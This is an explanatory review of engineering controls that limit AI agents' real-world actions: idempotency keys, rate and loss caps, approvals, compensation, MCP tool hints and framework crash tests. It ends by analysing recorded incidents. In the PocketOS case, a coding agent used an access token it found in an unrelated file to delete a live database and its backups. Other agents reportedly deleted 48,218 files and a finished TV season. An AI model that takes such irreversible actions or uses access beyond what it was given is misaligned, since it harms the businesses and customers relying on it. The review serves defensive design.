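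Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hidden risk, such as a secret sent outside or a cleanup command that deletes far too many files. The agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 without protection, and in none with Cordon. Imitations of existing defences, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped the action in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in the other 26.

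The researchers designed the workflows around five kinds of risk that become visible when someone looks at a whole task, as Cordon does. The perfect score shows that the design works on the problems it was built for, but other kinds of mistakes might get through. A refund paid under a misread policy involves no secret and no suspicious file, so Cordon would stop it only if someone had written the refund rule into its policy.

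Cordon had little effect on ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed every task in a subset of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, either way. Excluding the wait for approval, the risky workflows took 25–28% less time with Cordon. With the wait included, the average rose from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when the reviewer approved everything and to 31.1 when the reviewer approved some actions and rejected others. It fell to 23.6 when the reviewer rejected the risky actions, because the agent stopped early. When the reviewer approved everything, the approvals took about 12 seconds per task, and a real manager would often take far longer.

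Cordon was also better at undoing local changes than Git, the standard version control tool for code. In 15 trials where an agent had damaged a workspace, Cordon restored it with no differences left, and the task could resume every time. Git's reset command typically left 73 differences, and no task could resume. When Git's cleanup command was also used, 12 of the 15 tasks could resume, and changed file permissions caused the other three failures. Cordon cannot undo a message once it has been released, or a change that a tool makes to something Cordon does not track.

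### Who writes the undo?

Compensation requires someone to work out how to cancel each action. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, has the language model do this. It proposes that people check the results of an agent's actions afterwards, because results are often easier to judge than code. This is reasonable only if a bad result can be undone or the damage is small, so GoEX has one mechanism for undoing actions and another for limiting damage.

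For undo, the model writes a reverse call for each action, and GoEX records whether the reversal worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake for each kind of call. Even one mistake may be too many for a large payment, so developers can instead supply a fixed list of calls and their tested inverses. Even a simple inverse needs care, since undoing "send message" with "delete message" requires knowing how many messages to delete. For a database, GoEX can also keep a transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a correct undo but makes other users wait.

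GoEX limits the damage from actions that can't be undone by withholding credentials the user's request doesn't call for. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent receives the Slack credential but not the bank credential. The prototype chose credentials by looking for the service's name in the request, which would fail if the user described the service without naming it. Patil and colleagues offered GoEX as a design and ran no experiments on it.

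Chang and Geng's SagaLLM system defines the compensations when the user approves the plan. For a trip, each booking gets a matching cancellation, along with the reference numbers and deadlines that the cancellation will need. The system also records which bookings depend on which, so if a flight changes, it can cancel only the hotel night that no longer fits. Small separate agents check each step, because the main model can lose track of earlier facts in a long conversation.

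In March 2025, Chang and Geng illustrated the problem by giving models planning puzzles. In one, a traffic jam interrupted the plan at 1:00, and DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport, which he had already reached at 12:40. A booking agent that made this mistake might buy the same flight twice. SagaLLM's permanent log of completed actions is meant to prevent that. The evidence is four worked puzzles, with no real bookings or success rates.

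Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, with six models. Average scores rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and area and fell in 11. The two strongest models did worse in all three areas. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the simplified version may not represent SagaLLM fairly. Still, the results suggest that requiring a known compensation can hinder a capable agent.

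STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, has a dedicated agent for undoing failed repairs. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS saves the state of the system before each repair attempt and keeps a stack of the actions taken. It then measures how severe the fault is, and if the attempt made things worse, the undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, notes that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The method suits a server whose errors can be counted within seconds, but a wrong refund produces no such signal.

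A compensation is an action with consequences, so it needs the same controls as the original. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore requires separate permission for any compensation and never runs one automatically. Anyone compensating for an error must first find the affected actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that its refund policy was entered wrongly on Monday, it can list every refund that relied on that entry. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provided any way to roll back.

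### What no outer layer can do

Trofimov and Novikov argue that software that can only call tools from the outside can't handle some failures. One example is an action with an unknown outcome, because the software can't correctly choose whether to release or cancel the rest of the group until it learns what happened.

Atomix also can't guarantee that several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. Suppose the trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable conference ticket. Atomix can hold both purchases until everything else is ready, but then it has to make one of them first. If the second purchase fails, the traveller is stuck with the first. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which purchase went through. Only the sellers could prevent this, by offering a "prepare" step as in two-phase commit.

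The agent can still reduce the risk by choosing the order. If the flight purchase fails 1% of the time and the ticket purchase fails 5% of the time, buying the flight first leaves a useless flight in about 5% of trips (0.99 × 0.05). Buying the ticket first leaves a useless ticket in about 1% (0.95 × 0.01). The ticket should go first unless it costs more than about five times as much as the flight. If only one step is irreversible, it should go last.

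Compensation can't undo other people's reactions. If the client reads the email about the visit and turns down another meeting, a second email won't bring that meeting back. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The only protection is to hide an action from other people until it is final. Likewise, if two agents try to email the client different arrival times, software can decide in advance which email goes out, but it can't reorder the emails once the client has read both.

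An agent can't hold an action back until the end of a task if it needs the action's result to continue. For example, an agent negotiating a room rate can't learn whether the hotel will accept $500 a week until it sends the offer. An outbox would hold the offer until the task was finished, but the task can't finish without the hotel's reply. In such cases the agent has to act first and rely on compensating actions if the deal falls through.

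Sometimes the seller can provide the missing information in another way, such as a price quote. In an example by Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid €900 for a trip they won't take. A quote from each company would have shown the problem before the agent bought anything, and a temporary hold would have let it back out. Because a quote can go out of date, the purchase request should include the quoted price as a condition.

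## How do the controls combine in one action, and where do they conflict?

A single refund may need an idempotency key, a velocity cap, an approval, a check on the purchase and a record of the outcome. Each control works on its own, but one can weaken another if the software applies them in the wrong order.

### One £40 refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks the British retailer's agent to cancel an order for a £40 kettle that hasn't shipped. The retailer's token bucket allows a burst of 20 refunds and 30 more an hour. All its agents share a refund budget of £10,000 a day. A clerk must approve any refund over £30.

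| Step | What the software does | If it crashes just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the action | Saves a claim with the order, the amount and the customer's card | It finds the claim and continues |
| 2. Issue the key | Saves one idempotency key with the claim | It reuses the key |
| 3. Reserve | Sets aside £40 of the daily budget under that key | It finds the reservation and makes no second one |
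| 4. Get approval | Shows the clerk the claim and saves the decision | It finds the decision and does not ask again |
| 5. Check and release | Takes a token, then marks the order "cancelled" only if it is still unshipped | The order is cancelled and the refund is due, so it goes on to step 6 |
| 6. Send | Marks the refund "in progress", then sends the request | The provider may have paid, so it goes on to step 7 |
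| 7. Reconcile | Asks the provider what happened, or resends under the same key | It asks again |
| 8. Settle | Counts the £40 as spent, or returns it if the provider confirms that no money moved | It settles again, and the second settlement changes nothing |

If the kettle has already shipped, the order system rejects the cancellation in step 5, and the software returns both the token and the £40.

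The first three steps can share one database transaction, so a crash never leaves a reservation without a claim. *Agent libOS* groups its preparation this way and rechecks permissions and the target's state just before contacting a provider. After a crash, it releases the reservation only if it can certify that sending never began, and it never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence of that.

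If the software crashes during step 5 after cancelling the order, it may repeat the cancellation when it restarts. The first cancellation raised the order's version from 17 to 18, so if the repeat requires version 17, the order system rejects it, and the software may wrongly infer that the warehouse shipped the kettle. The simpler runtimes in Xu's ledger experiment got the same rejection whenever they lost the reply to a conditional change. The retailer can prevent the mistaken inference by saving the claim number with the cancellation, so the software can identify the change as its own.

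This record-keeping adds modest overhead. Xu's full runtime used a median of four more database transactions per action than the simplest one, and about 10 kB more storage.

Holding reservations after unknown outcomes can take up much of a budget. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) describes software that reserved the highest possible charge before each of 221 paid requests to a model. The 215 requests with a confirmed charge cost $0.12 in total. The other six kept their full reservations, which made up two-thirds of the $0.36 total. A £40 refund reserves only £40, but 250 unresolved refunds of that size would still fill the retailer's daily budget.

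### Retries and the cap

If the payment provider is down and every attempt takes a token, four refunds attempted five times each will empty the bucket before any customer has received money. Each claim should therefore take one token, however often the software resends the request. *Agent libOS* likewise counts all retries of a model call as part of one logical call. Because retries then take no extra tokens, the cap no longer limits traffic to the provider, and the retry loop needs its own limit.

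Settlement also needs to be idempotent. *The Irreversibility Budget* requires that confirming a reservation twice has the same effect as confirming it once, although its simulation did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

A refusal by the cap can provoke retries. The agent may ask again at once, or word the refund differently and create a second claim. Giving a clear reason for the refusal probably helps. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks that included an attack. The agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when refusals came with structured feedback, and 55 when the reason also guided their new plan. Those refusals concerned permissions, not caps. For a cap, the tool could report that the refund is queued until 14:20 and that the agent should not request it again. The queue still needs an expiry time or someone to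 inspect it.

The software must not save the refusal as the final result for the key, or every later attempt with that key will return the same refusal, even after the bucket has refilled. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Stripe saves no result when it rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit, so the caller can retry with the same key later.

The refund tool should also look up the key before it checks the cap. If it checks the cap first, an agent that retries a refund that has already been paid may learn only that the cap has been reached, and may offer store credit to a customer who already has the money. This order requires a database read for every request, even during a flood of them.

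### Approvals that take hours

In the walkthrough, the software reserves the budget before approval but takes the token afterwards. If it took the token first, 140 refunds (20 + 30 × 4) could pile up while the clerk was away for four hours, and all of them could go out within a minute of the clerk's return. Taking tokens at release limits that burst to 20, but the last of the 140 customers waits another four hours after the clerk approves the refund.

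Reserving the budget early makes that money unavailable to other refunds during the wait. An attacker could make an agent open hundreds of claims to tie up the budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* acknowledges this risk and lists the expiry of old reservations among its remedies. A reservation can safely expire before the software sends the refund, but never afterwards while the outcome is unknown. If it does expire, there may be no budget left when a late approval arrives.

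The facts behind an approval can also change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The paper's software saves the facts and rules behind each approval and checks, just before sending, whether any of them has changed.

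In a replay of 42 scripted cases, the software caught all 15 approvals that went out of date. It held 14 of the actions and had to compensate for the other, because the facts changed after it had sent the request. A version that checked only once caught none, because it could not detect later changes. The extra checks raised the number of proposed actions sent to a person from 5 to 14, out of 43. They also held one action needlessly, when an amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

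The software monitors only facts that matter to the decision. In five further cases, where nothing relevant changed, a version that reacted to every change made 74 repeat decisions and withdrew five valid approvals. The selective version did neither. But someone has to list the relevant facts, and an approval can stay in force after a change to a relevant fact missing from the list.

*Faramesh* (2026), another control layer for agents, treats the approval itself as just one more fact to weigh when it evaluates the action again.

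A single-use approval, as in the design by Zhang and colleagues, can block a legitimate retry after a crash, so the clerk has to approve the refund again. If the first attempt went through, the new approval could lead to a second payment. This risk is common because agents often repeat requests. Xu and colleagues ran three families of models on 282 risky actions with uncertain outcomes, for 10,152 runs. The models requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs, and in 58% when the reply had been lost. A system that tracks only its single-use approval codes would issue a new code for each repeated request.

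CapLease ties the approval to the action and to the user's original confirmation. A retry resumes the same attempt under the same key, and CapLease matches a repeated request to the existing record instead of creating a new approval. This requires recognising a request even when it is reworded. Tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent requests that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%, but developers have to write and maintain those rules.

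The provider's clock starts when it first receives the key, so a long wait for approval before the first request does not bring the key closer to expiry. But if the reply to a request is lost and the clerk approves a retry 25 hours after the first attempt, Stripe may already have deleted a version 1 key. Resending is then dangerous, so the software should reconcile instead, although some customers will have to wait until the retailer can check the provider's records.

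The retailer must keep its own record of each claim for longer than the longest approval takes. If it deletes claims after 24 hours, an agent that asks again on the second day creates a second claim with a new key, and the clerk may approve both.

### When the cap stops a group halfway

The software should either cancel the kettle order and pay the refund, or do neither. If it cancelled the order and then found the token bucket empty, the customer would have neither the kettle nor the money. Step 5 therefore takes the token before it cancels the order.

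A larger group of actions should reserve rate-limit tokens for all of them in one step before the first begins. Other actions can't use those tokens while the group runs, and some groups will need more tokens than the bucket can hold. For example, a customer who returns 25 items under separate claims needs 25 tokens, but the bucket holds only 20. The retailer could combine the refunds into one payment, with a cap on its value, or pass the group to a person.

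The group may also need room under the caps for compensating actions. If the provider refuses the refund after the order system has cancelled the order, the agent may have to issue store credit instead, and a cap on credits could block that too. A small separate allowance for compensating actions prevents this but leaves less room for ordinary ones.

### Mistakes in the order of steps

| Mistake | What can happen to the £40 refund |
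|---|---|
| Create the key inside the retry loop | Each attempt looks like a new refund, so five attempts can pay £200 |
| Count the refund after sending it | Several agents see the same free room and together exceed the cap |
| Return the reservation after a timeout | Another refund uses the room, although the provider may have paid the first |
| Mark the approval as used after sending | A crash in between leaves the approval valid for a second refund |
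| Check the order, then put the refund in a queue | The warehouse ships the kettle during the wait |
| Send the refund before an approval pause in the same step | Resuming the step sends it again |

In Li's experiments, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% of runs when every service accepted idempotency keys. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. Where only some services accepted keys, silent retries by the software around the agent reduced the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. That share reached 99% when every service accepted keys and software attached them.

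*Token Budgets* (2026) used spending on model calls to test the mistake of checking a cap first and counting later. Three agents each checked a shared cap of 60 units before any of them had spent anything. All three passed the check, and together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs. When the software used a lock and reserved the money in advance, no run exceeded the cap.

LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, so a side effect placed before an approval pause can run twice. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this problem: the effect ran once before the pause and again after it. Putting the approval and the payment in separate steps avoids this repeat, but the payment still needs an idempotency key in case its own step restarts.

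### Tests of several controls together

An August 2026 simulation compared four designs for sending 10,000 outbound actions. It assumed that the policy had changed in 9% of cases, that 21% lacked human approval, and that each workflow resumed one to three times.

| | No gate | Approval only | Approval and a policy check before sending | The same, with a lasting record of each key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
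| Actions sent | 12,114 | 9,570 | 8,691 | 7,177 |
| Duplicates | 2,114 | 1,673 | 1,514 | 0 |
| Against current policy | 1,106 | 879 | 0 | 0 |
| Without approval | 2,544 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval reduces duplicates by 441 only because fewer actions go out. Each of the first three designs sends about 21 duplicates for every 100 distinct actions. The last design sends none because it allows each key to be used for only one send. The figures illustrate what each gate does under assumed rates and are not evidence of how often real agents send duplicates.

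Xu and colleagues provide a stronger test of approval and duplicate protection together. In 282 workflows, permission checks alone blocked every unauthorised first action but no duplicates. A lasting record of used approvals blocked every duplicate but no unauthorised first actions, and the combination blocked both. They then killed and restarted the software at twelve points in 12,000 trials. When the receiver honoured the idempotency key, no action took effect twice, but when it did not, duplicates returned. The tests limited how often each approval could be used but included no velocity cap.

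*Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) tested crashes together with a budget in a simulation of agents that run training experiments. After each of 240 crashes, the final records and budget matched those of an uninterrupted run, but in 30 cases the agent had made one planning call twice. If that call had been a refund, the customer could have been paid twice, receiving £80, while the retailer's books still balanced. A test of the full refund sequence should therefore count payments at the provider rather than rely on the retailer's records.

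## How much of this do current tools and agent frameworks provide?

A retailer can build the full refund sequence around one payment provider it knows well, but an agent that uses many other companies' tools depends on what each tool offers and declares. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The tool's owner runs an MCP server. The software around the agent, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. To pay a refund, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments, usually as the model wrote them.

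### Four hints

Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog defines the hints and gives their default values.

| Hint | What "yes" means | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | A repeat with the same arguments has no further effect | No |
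| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

A client can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But nothing enforces them, so a server could label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Even accurate hints leave out most of what a refund needs. For example, an action can be non-destructive but still irreversible. A developer could fairly mark an email tool as non-destructive because it only adds a message, but nobody can take that message back.

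The idempotent hint has a similar gap. Suppose a refund tool takes an order number and an amount. A "no" means only that repeating the call is unsafe. A "yes" means the client can repeat the call after a timeout, but the hint doesn't specify how long the server will recognise the repeat. The client also can't request a second, legitimate $40 refund on the same order, because the hint supplies no key to distinguish it from a retry. Trofimov and Novikov note that no hint covers status queries or compensation either.

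A developer can add an idempotency key as an ordinary tool argument, as Munjal did with a refund tool in a talk at the MCP Dev Summit. But the client, not the model, has to supply the key, and the client needs special code for each tool because MCP has no standard name for that argument.

### What changed in 2026

MarlzRana's *wip* (2026), a demonstration posted in March, would have let a client retry a timed-out call with the same idempotency key. A reviewer closed it the same day because the MCP specification had no field for the key. The project had left idempotency keys to a later proposal, which nobody had filed.

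The July 2026 revision doesn't list a key among its changes either, and it makes lost replies harder to recover. Previously, a client could reconnect and collect a missed reply. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken connection now loses the reply, and the client must resend the call as a new request with a new number, so the server can't use the number to recognise a repeat.

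Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must also treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as it can. By then it may already have paid the refund, so if the client resends the call to a tool without an idempotency key, the server may pay it twice. In May 2026 guidance quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, the US National Security Agency noted that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

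The revision also lets a tool pause and request input from the user. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, a tool returns the question "Delete 3 files?" with saved state. The client then resends the original call with the user's answer and the saved state, so any copy of the server can handle it. The copies would need a shared record of used confirmations to prevent one "yes" from authorising two refunds, and the developer has to build that record.

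Velocity caps benefit more, because each call over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway, a checkpoint that all calls pass through, can therefore count calls to the refund tool without reading their contents. A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers. These can't be decimals, but a refund tool could expose the amount as a whole number of pence, and the gateway could cap the total. An agent couldn't evade the cap by understating the amount in the header, because the server must reject a call whose header doesn't match its contents.

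### Tasks as a status query

MCP's nearest equivalent to a status query is the task, a saved record of a potentially long call. The server returns the task's identifier instead of a result, and the client checks the status repeatedly until the work ends. MCP added tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025. The July revision moved them to an optional extension, which works only if both client and server support it.

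*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) requires the server to save a task before returning its identifier. A client that saved the identifier can therefore check on a refund when it restarts after a crash. But only the server decides whether a call becomes a task, so the client can't require a task for every refund.

The message carrying the identifier can also get lost, so using an identifier only moves the unknown outcome one request earlier, as Trofimov and Novikov point out. The November version had a command for listing tasks, but the July revision removed it because a server without sessions can't safely determine whose tasks to show. A client that never received the identifier now has no standard way to find the task.

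A task's "completed" status also covers calls in which the tool reported an error, so the client has to check the result before it closes the claim. The server may discard a task after a time that it sets, which is one minute in Chang and McCaffrey's example. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains that the server need not stop the work when a client asks to cancel a task, and cancellation doesn't undo a refund that has gone out.

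### What servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use the four hints. On 27 July 2026, they took the 18,688 servers in the official MCP registry and tried to contact the 9,234 that offered a remote connection. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Of all the tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. A single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%. Trofimov and Novikov caution that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose its value.

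Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. Another 26.0% had no hints, and MCP's defaults treat such tools as potentially destructive. A client that follows the defaults would therefore have to be cautious with at least 29% of the tools, many of which may only look things up.

The census recorded the hints that tools declare, without calling the tools to check them. A refund tool marked idempotent may therefore still pay twice, and one with no hints may recognise repeated requests. The count also leaves out servers that run only on the user's machine and the nearly half of remote servers that didn't respond. These may include many tools for private company systems, where a mistake could do more harm.

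### Five frameworks after a restart

An agent framework also needs to avoid repeating finished work when it resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested this in five frameworks, using scripted workflows without a language model so that each test would run the same way every time. Khan interrupted the workflows by raising an error or killing the process, then resumed them. Counters outside the frameworks' saved state recorded every effect.

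| Framework | What happened to finished work |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It ran again after a crash, but not after a pause for approval |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It ran again after a restore |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | It did not run again in a two-step design; in another design, code before a pause ran again |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It did not run again, but a workflow that crashed during a step could not resume |
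| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | It did not run again when Khan restored the saved state |

According to LlamaIndex's documentation, code before a pause may run again. CrewAI's documentation says that its checkpoint feature resumes without repeating completed work, but a test contradicted this. The first step added 1 to a total and finished, then the second step, which was supposed to add 10, crashed. After the restore, both steps ran, so the first step's outside effect happened twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the total from zero, so it came to the correct 11 and CrewAI's own records didn't show the repeat.

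LangGraph repeated finished work even after saving the result. In one workflow with five save operations, Khan killed the process after each operation in turn. LangGraph reran finished work in all four cases where the workflow was still incomplete.

LangGraph also mishandled approvals. A second copy of an approval had no effect if it arrived after the workflow had finished. But when two processes delivered the same approval at the same moment, the approved step ran twice in all ten trials, with each of the two databases Khan tried. A clerk's double-click or a duplicated webhook could cause this. In a larger test, between two and sixteen processes delivered one approval at slightly different times. Over 400 runs, the step ran 2,628 times instead of 400.

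Duplicate approvals can each take effect for about as long as the approved step takes to run. When the step took two seconds, four copies of an approval arrived within a second of each other and all took effect. A refund tool that waits several seconds for a payment provider would carry the same risk.

LangGraph also reused an earlier "yes" when someone returned to the saved approval point and answered "no". This happened in all 80 runs with live agents based on two Claude models. A clerk who tried to reverse a refund decision this way could trigger a second refund.

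Khan's optional add-on prevents simultaneous approvals from each taking effect by using what is effectively a conditional write. It marks the approval as used in the shared database before the step starts and refuses every other copy. In each of ten trials per database, exactly one copy took effect.

The study shows that these failures can occur but doesn't measure how often. It is consistent with the survey of 12 frameworks by Zheng and colleagues. The results may change between versions. Two other faults that users reported in LangGraph 1.1 releases were gone by 1.2.9, so a company should repeat such tests after each upgrade.

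Durable-execution services save each finished step so that a program can continue after a crash. They don't remove the need for idempotency keys either, because an interrupted step may run again. AWS's service, for example, reruns it by default.

### Limits at Amazon's gateway

AWS offers some of the missing limits in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AgentCore has a gateway between the agents and their tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway has been able since March 2026 to check each request against a company's rules. The rules run outside the agent's code, so the agent can't change or skip them.

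Those rules checked each request on its own. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules, added in August 2026, that depend on what the agent has already done. A company can refuse an action once the number of earlier actions, or the sum of their amounts, is too high. It can also require one action before another. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour.

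As written, that rule doesn't use up the approval. If the agent repeats the sale 20 minutes later, the approval is still less than an hour old, so the gateway allows the repeat. The company would need a second rule that limits the number of sales.

A bigger limitation is that each rule covers only one session, a group of requests under an identifier that the caller supplies. A new session starts with an empty history. If the shop with the mistaken storm refunds opened a new session for each customer, its agent could pay all 4,000 refunds without the count in any session going above one. The shop's own software should therefore choose the identifier and reuse it when an agent restarts.

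When a manager adds or updates such a rule, AWS also ends the open sessions, and the totals in the new ones start from zero. If a shop lowers its limit at noon because refunds look too high, the morning's refunds won't count toward the new limit. Before enforcing a new rule, the shop can run it in a log-only mode to see how many deserved refunds it would block.

The gateway records an action's response only when the action is complete, so a rule that adds up the amounts in completed refunds could miss several that are still in progress. AWS advises callers to wait for the response before sending a request that depends on it. A rule can cover at most 24 hours, so a monthly limit on slow losses has to be enforced outside the gateway.

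At the same time, AWS added rate limits that apply to each user across sessions. They can cap requests, the amount of text models process, and how long connections stay open. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that retries a failing tool all night. The limits use periods of a second or a minute, so they are better suited to stopping runaway loops than to limiting refunds. Even one refund a minute comes to 480 in eight hours, compared with the 260 that the British retailer's token bucket allowed. At £40 each, 480 refunds would total £19,200.

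Neither feature provides a shared loss budget for a group of agents like the fifty purchasing agents. Dogwood, the language companies use to write the new rules, may eventually help, because its planned features include rules for groups of agents, such as handoffs and locks (InfoQ, 2026).

### Enforced, advisory or absent

The table covers MCP after its July 2026 revision, the frameworks Khan tested, and AgentCore. "Absent" means none of them provides the control as standard, although an individual tool may. Research systems such as Atomix supply some of the missing controls through adapters the operator has to write.

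| Control | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Check each call against company rules | Enforced | At the AgentCore gateway |
| Cap on each user's requests | Enforced | Per second or minute, in AgentCore |
| Cap on a running total | Enforced within a session | Up to 24 hours, in AgentCore |
| Status query | Enforced if the server creates a task | Optional in MCP, and useless if the identifier is lost |
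| Use an approval only once | Partly enforced | LangGraph failed when copies arrived together |
| Avoid repeating finished work after a crash | Varies by framework | LangGraph and CrewAI repeated it |
| Warning that a tool is destructive | Advisory | An MCP hint |
| Statement that a repeat is safe | Advisory | An MCP hint |
| Standard idempotency key | Absent | Each tool can define its own argument |
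| Standard way to declare a compensation | Absent | The operator has to find out for each tool |
| Standard conditional write | Absent | Each tool can accept a version number |
| Shared loss budget across agents | Absent | The company has to build its own |
| Release several tools' actions together | Absent | Needs a "prepare" step from each provider |

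## Which recorded agent failures would these controls have stopped?

Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 give a rough test of the controls. Holding the action or delaying when it became final would have helped most often. A velocity cap would have made a large difference in only one or two cases, and an idempotency key would have mattered in at most one.

| Incident | Velocity cap | Idempotency key | Conditional write | Hold or delay |
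|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database with one call | No | No | Yes, if the host required one | Yes |
| An agent deletes 48,218 files | Yes, if it counts files | No | Unknown | Yes |
| A finished television season disappears | Unknown | No | Unknown | Probably |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | No | No | No | Only with a review |
| Agents submit 20 visa applications | Perhaps some of them | Unlikely | No | Only with a review |
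| An agent submits a form several times by mistake | All but the first | All but the first, if it was the same form | No | Only with a review |

These answers rest on two unsafe assumptions, that the agent could not have got around the control and that it would not have tried something else after a refusal.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in a test environment. According to Crane's account in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company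 that hosts PocketOS's systems.

The volume held live customer data. The database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes rental firms that could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine reported that the latest restore point was months old and that recent data could not be fully recovered. But Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was back with "all their data". PocketOS therefore recovered its data in full after about three days, although the claim that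 nothing was missing comes from Railway.

A count cap would not have stopped the deletion, because there was only one. An irreversibility budget could have blocked the call if someone had assigned the loss of a live database a value above the limit. An idempotency key would not have helped, because the agent did not repeat any action.

A condition on the request might have prevented the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but whatever the agent believed, a command to delete the volume only if no live service used it would have failed. An agent that guesses is unlikely to add such a condition, so Railway would have had to require it.

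A delay before deletion is the clearest remedy. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for other programs, erased them at once. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion. Railway has since added that delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), and Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

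The agent wrote its own request to delete the volume, using a token it had found rather than a tool that PocketOS had given it, so a cap or an approval step in the software around its usual tools would have missed the call. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion without any of the other controls.

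The API fault didn't depend on AI either. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer used the same call and deleted the wrong one of two conflicting volumes, as antjanlaban wrote in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

Railway's delay applies to deleting a volume, but not to a command that erases only the tables inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad had run such a command on a live database and had to ask Railway to look for an off-site copy.

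### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies only on the developer's account of the incident, and the developer later removed the post.

If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. A token bucket with a capacity of 100 deletions and a refill of 100 an hour would have allowed at most

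100 + 100 × 103/3600 ≈ 102.9

or 102 whole files. The cap would have saved 48,116 files, or 99.8% of them. Human supervision could not have come close. A developer who noticed the problem and stopped the agent within ten seconds would still have lost nearly 4,700 files.

A cap on deletions has to count files rather than tool calls, because a single call can delete a folder and everything in it. But a file cap interferes with ordinary work, because developers routinely delete thousands of temporary files that their tools can regenerate.

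Moving deleted files to a recoverable folder, or saving a snapshot before each command, avoids that problem. The agent can delete any number of files, and the developer can restore them. This uses disk space, and the agent must not have permission to empty the folder or delete the snapshots. A cap is still useful as an alarm, since at 468 files a second it would first refuse a deletion after about a fifth of a second.

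### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

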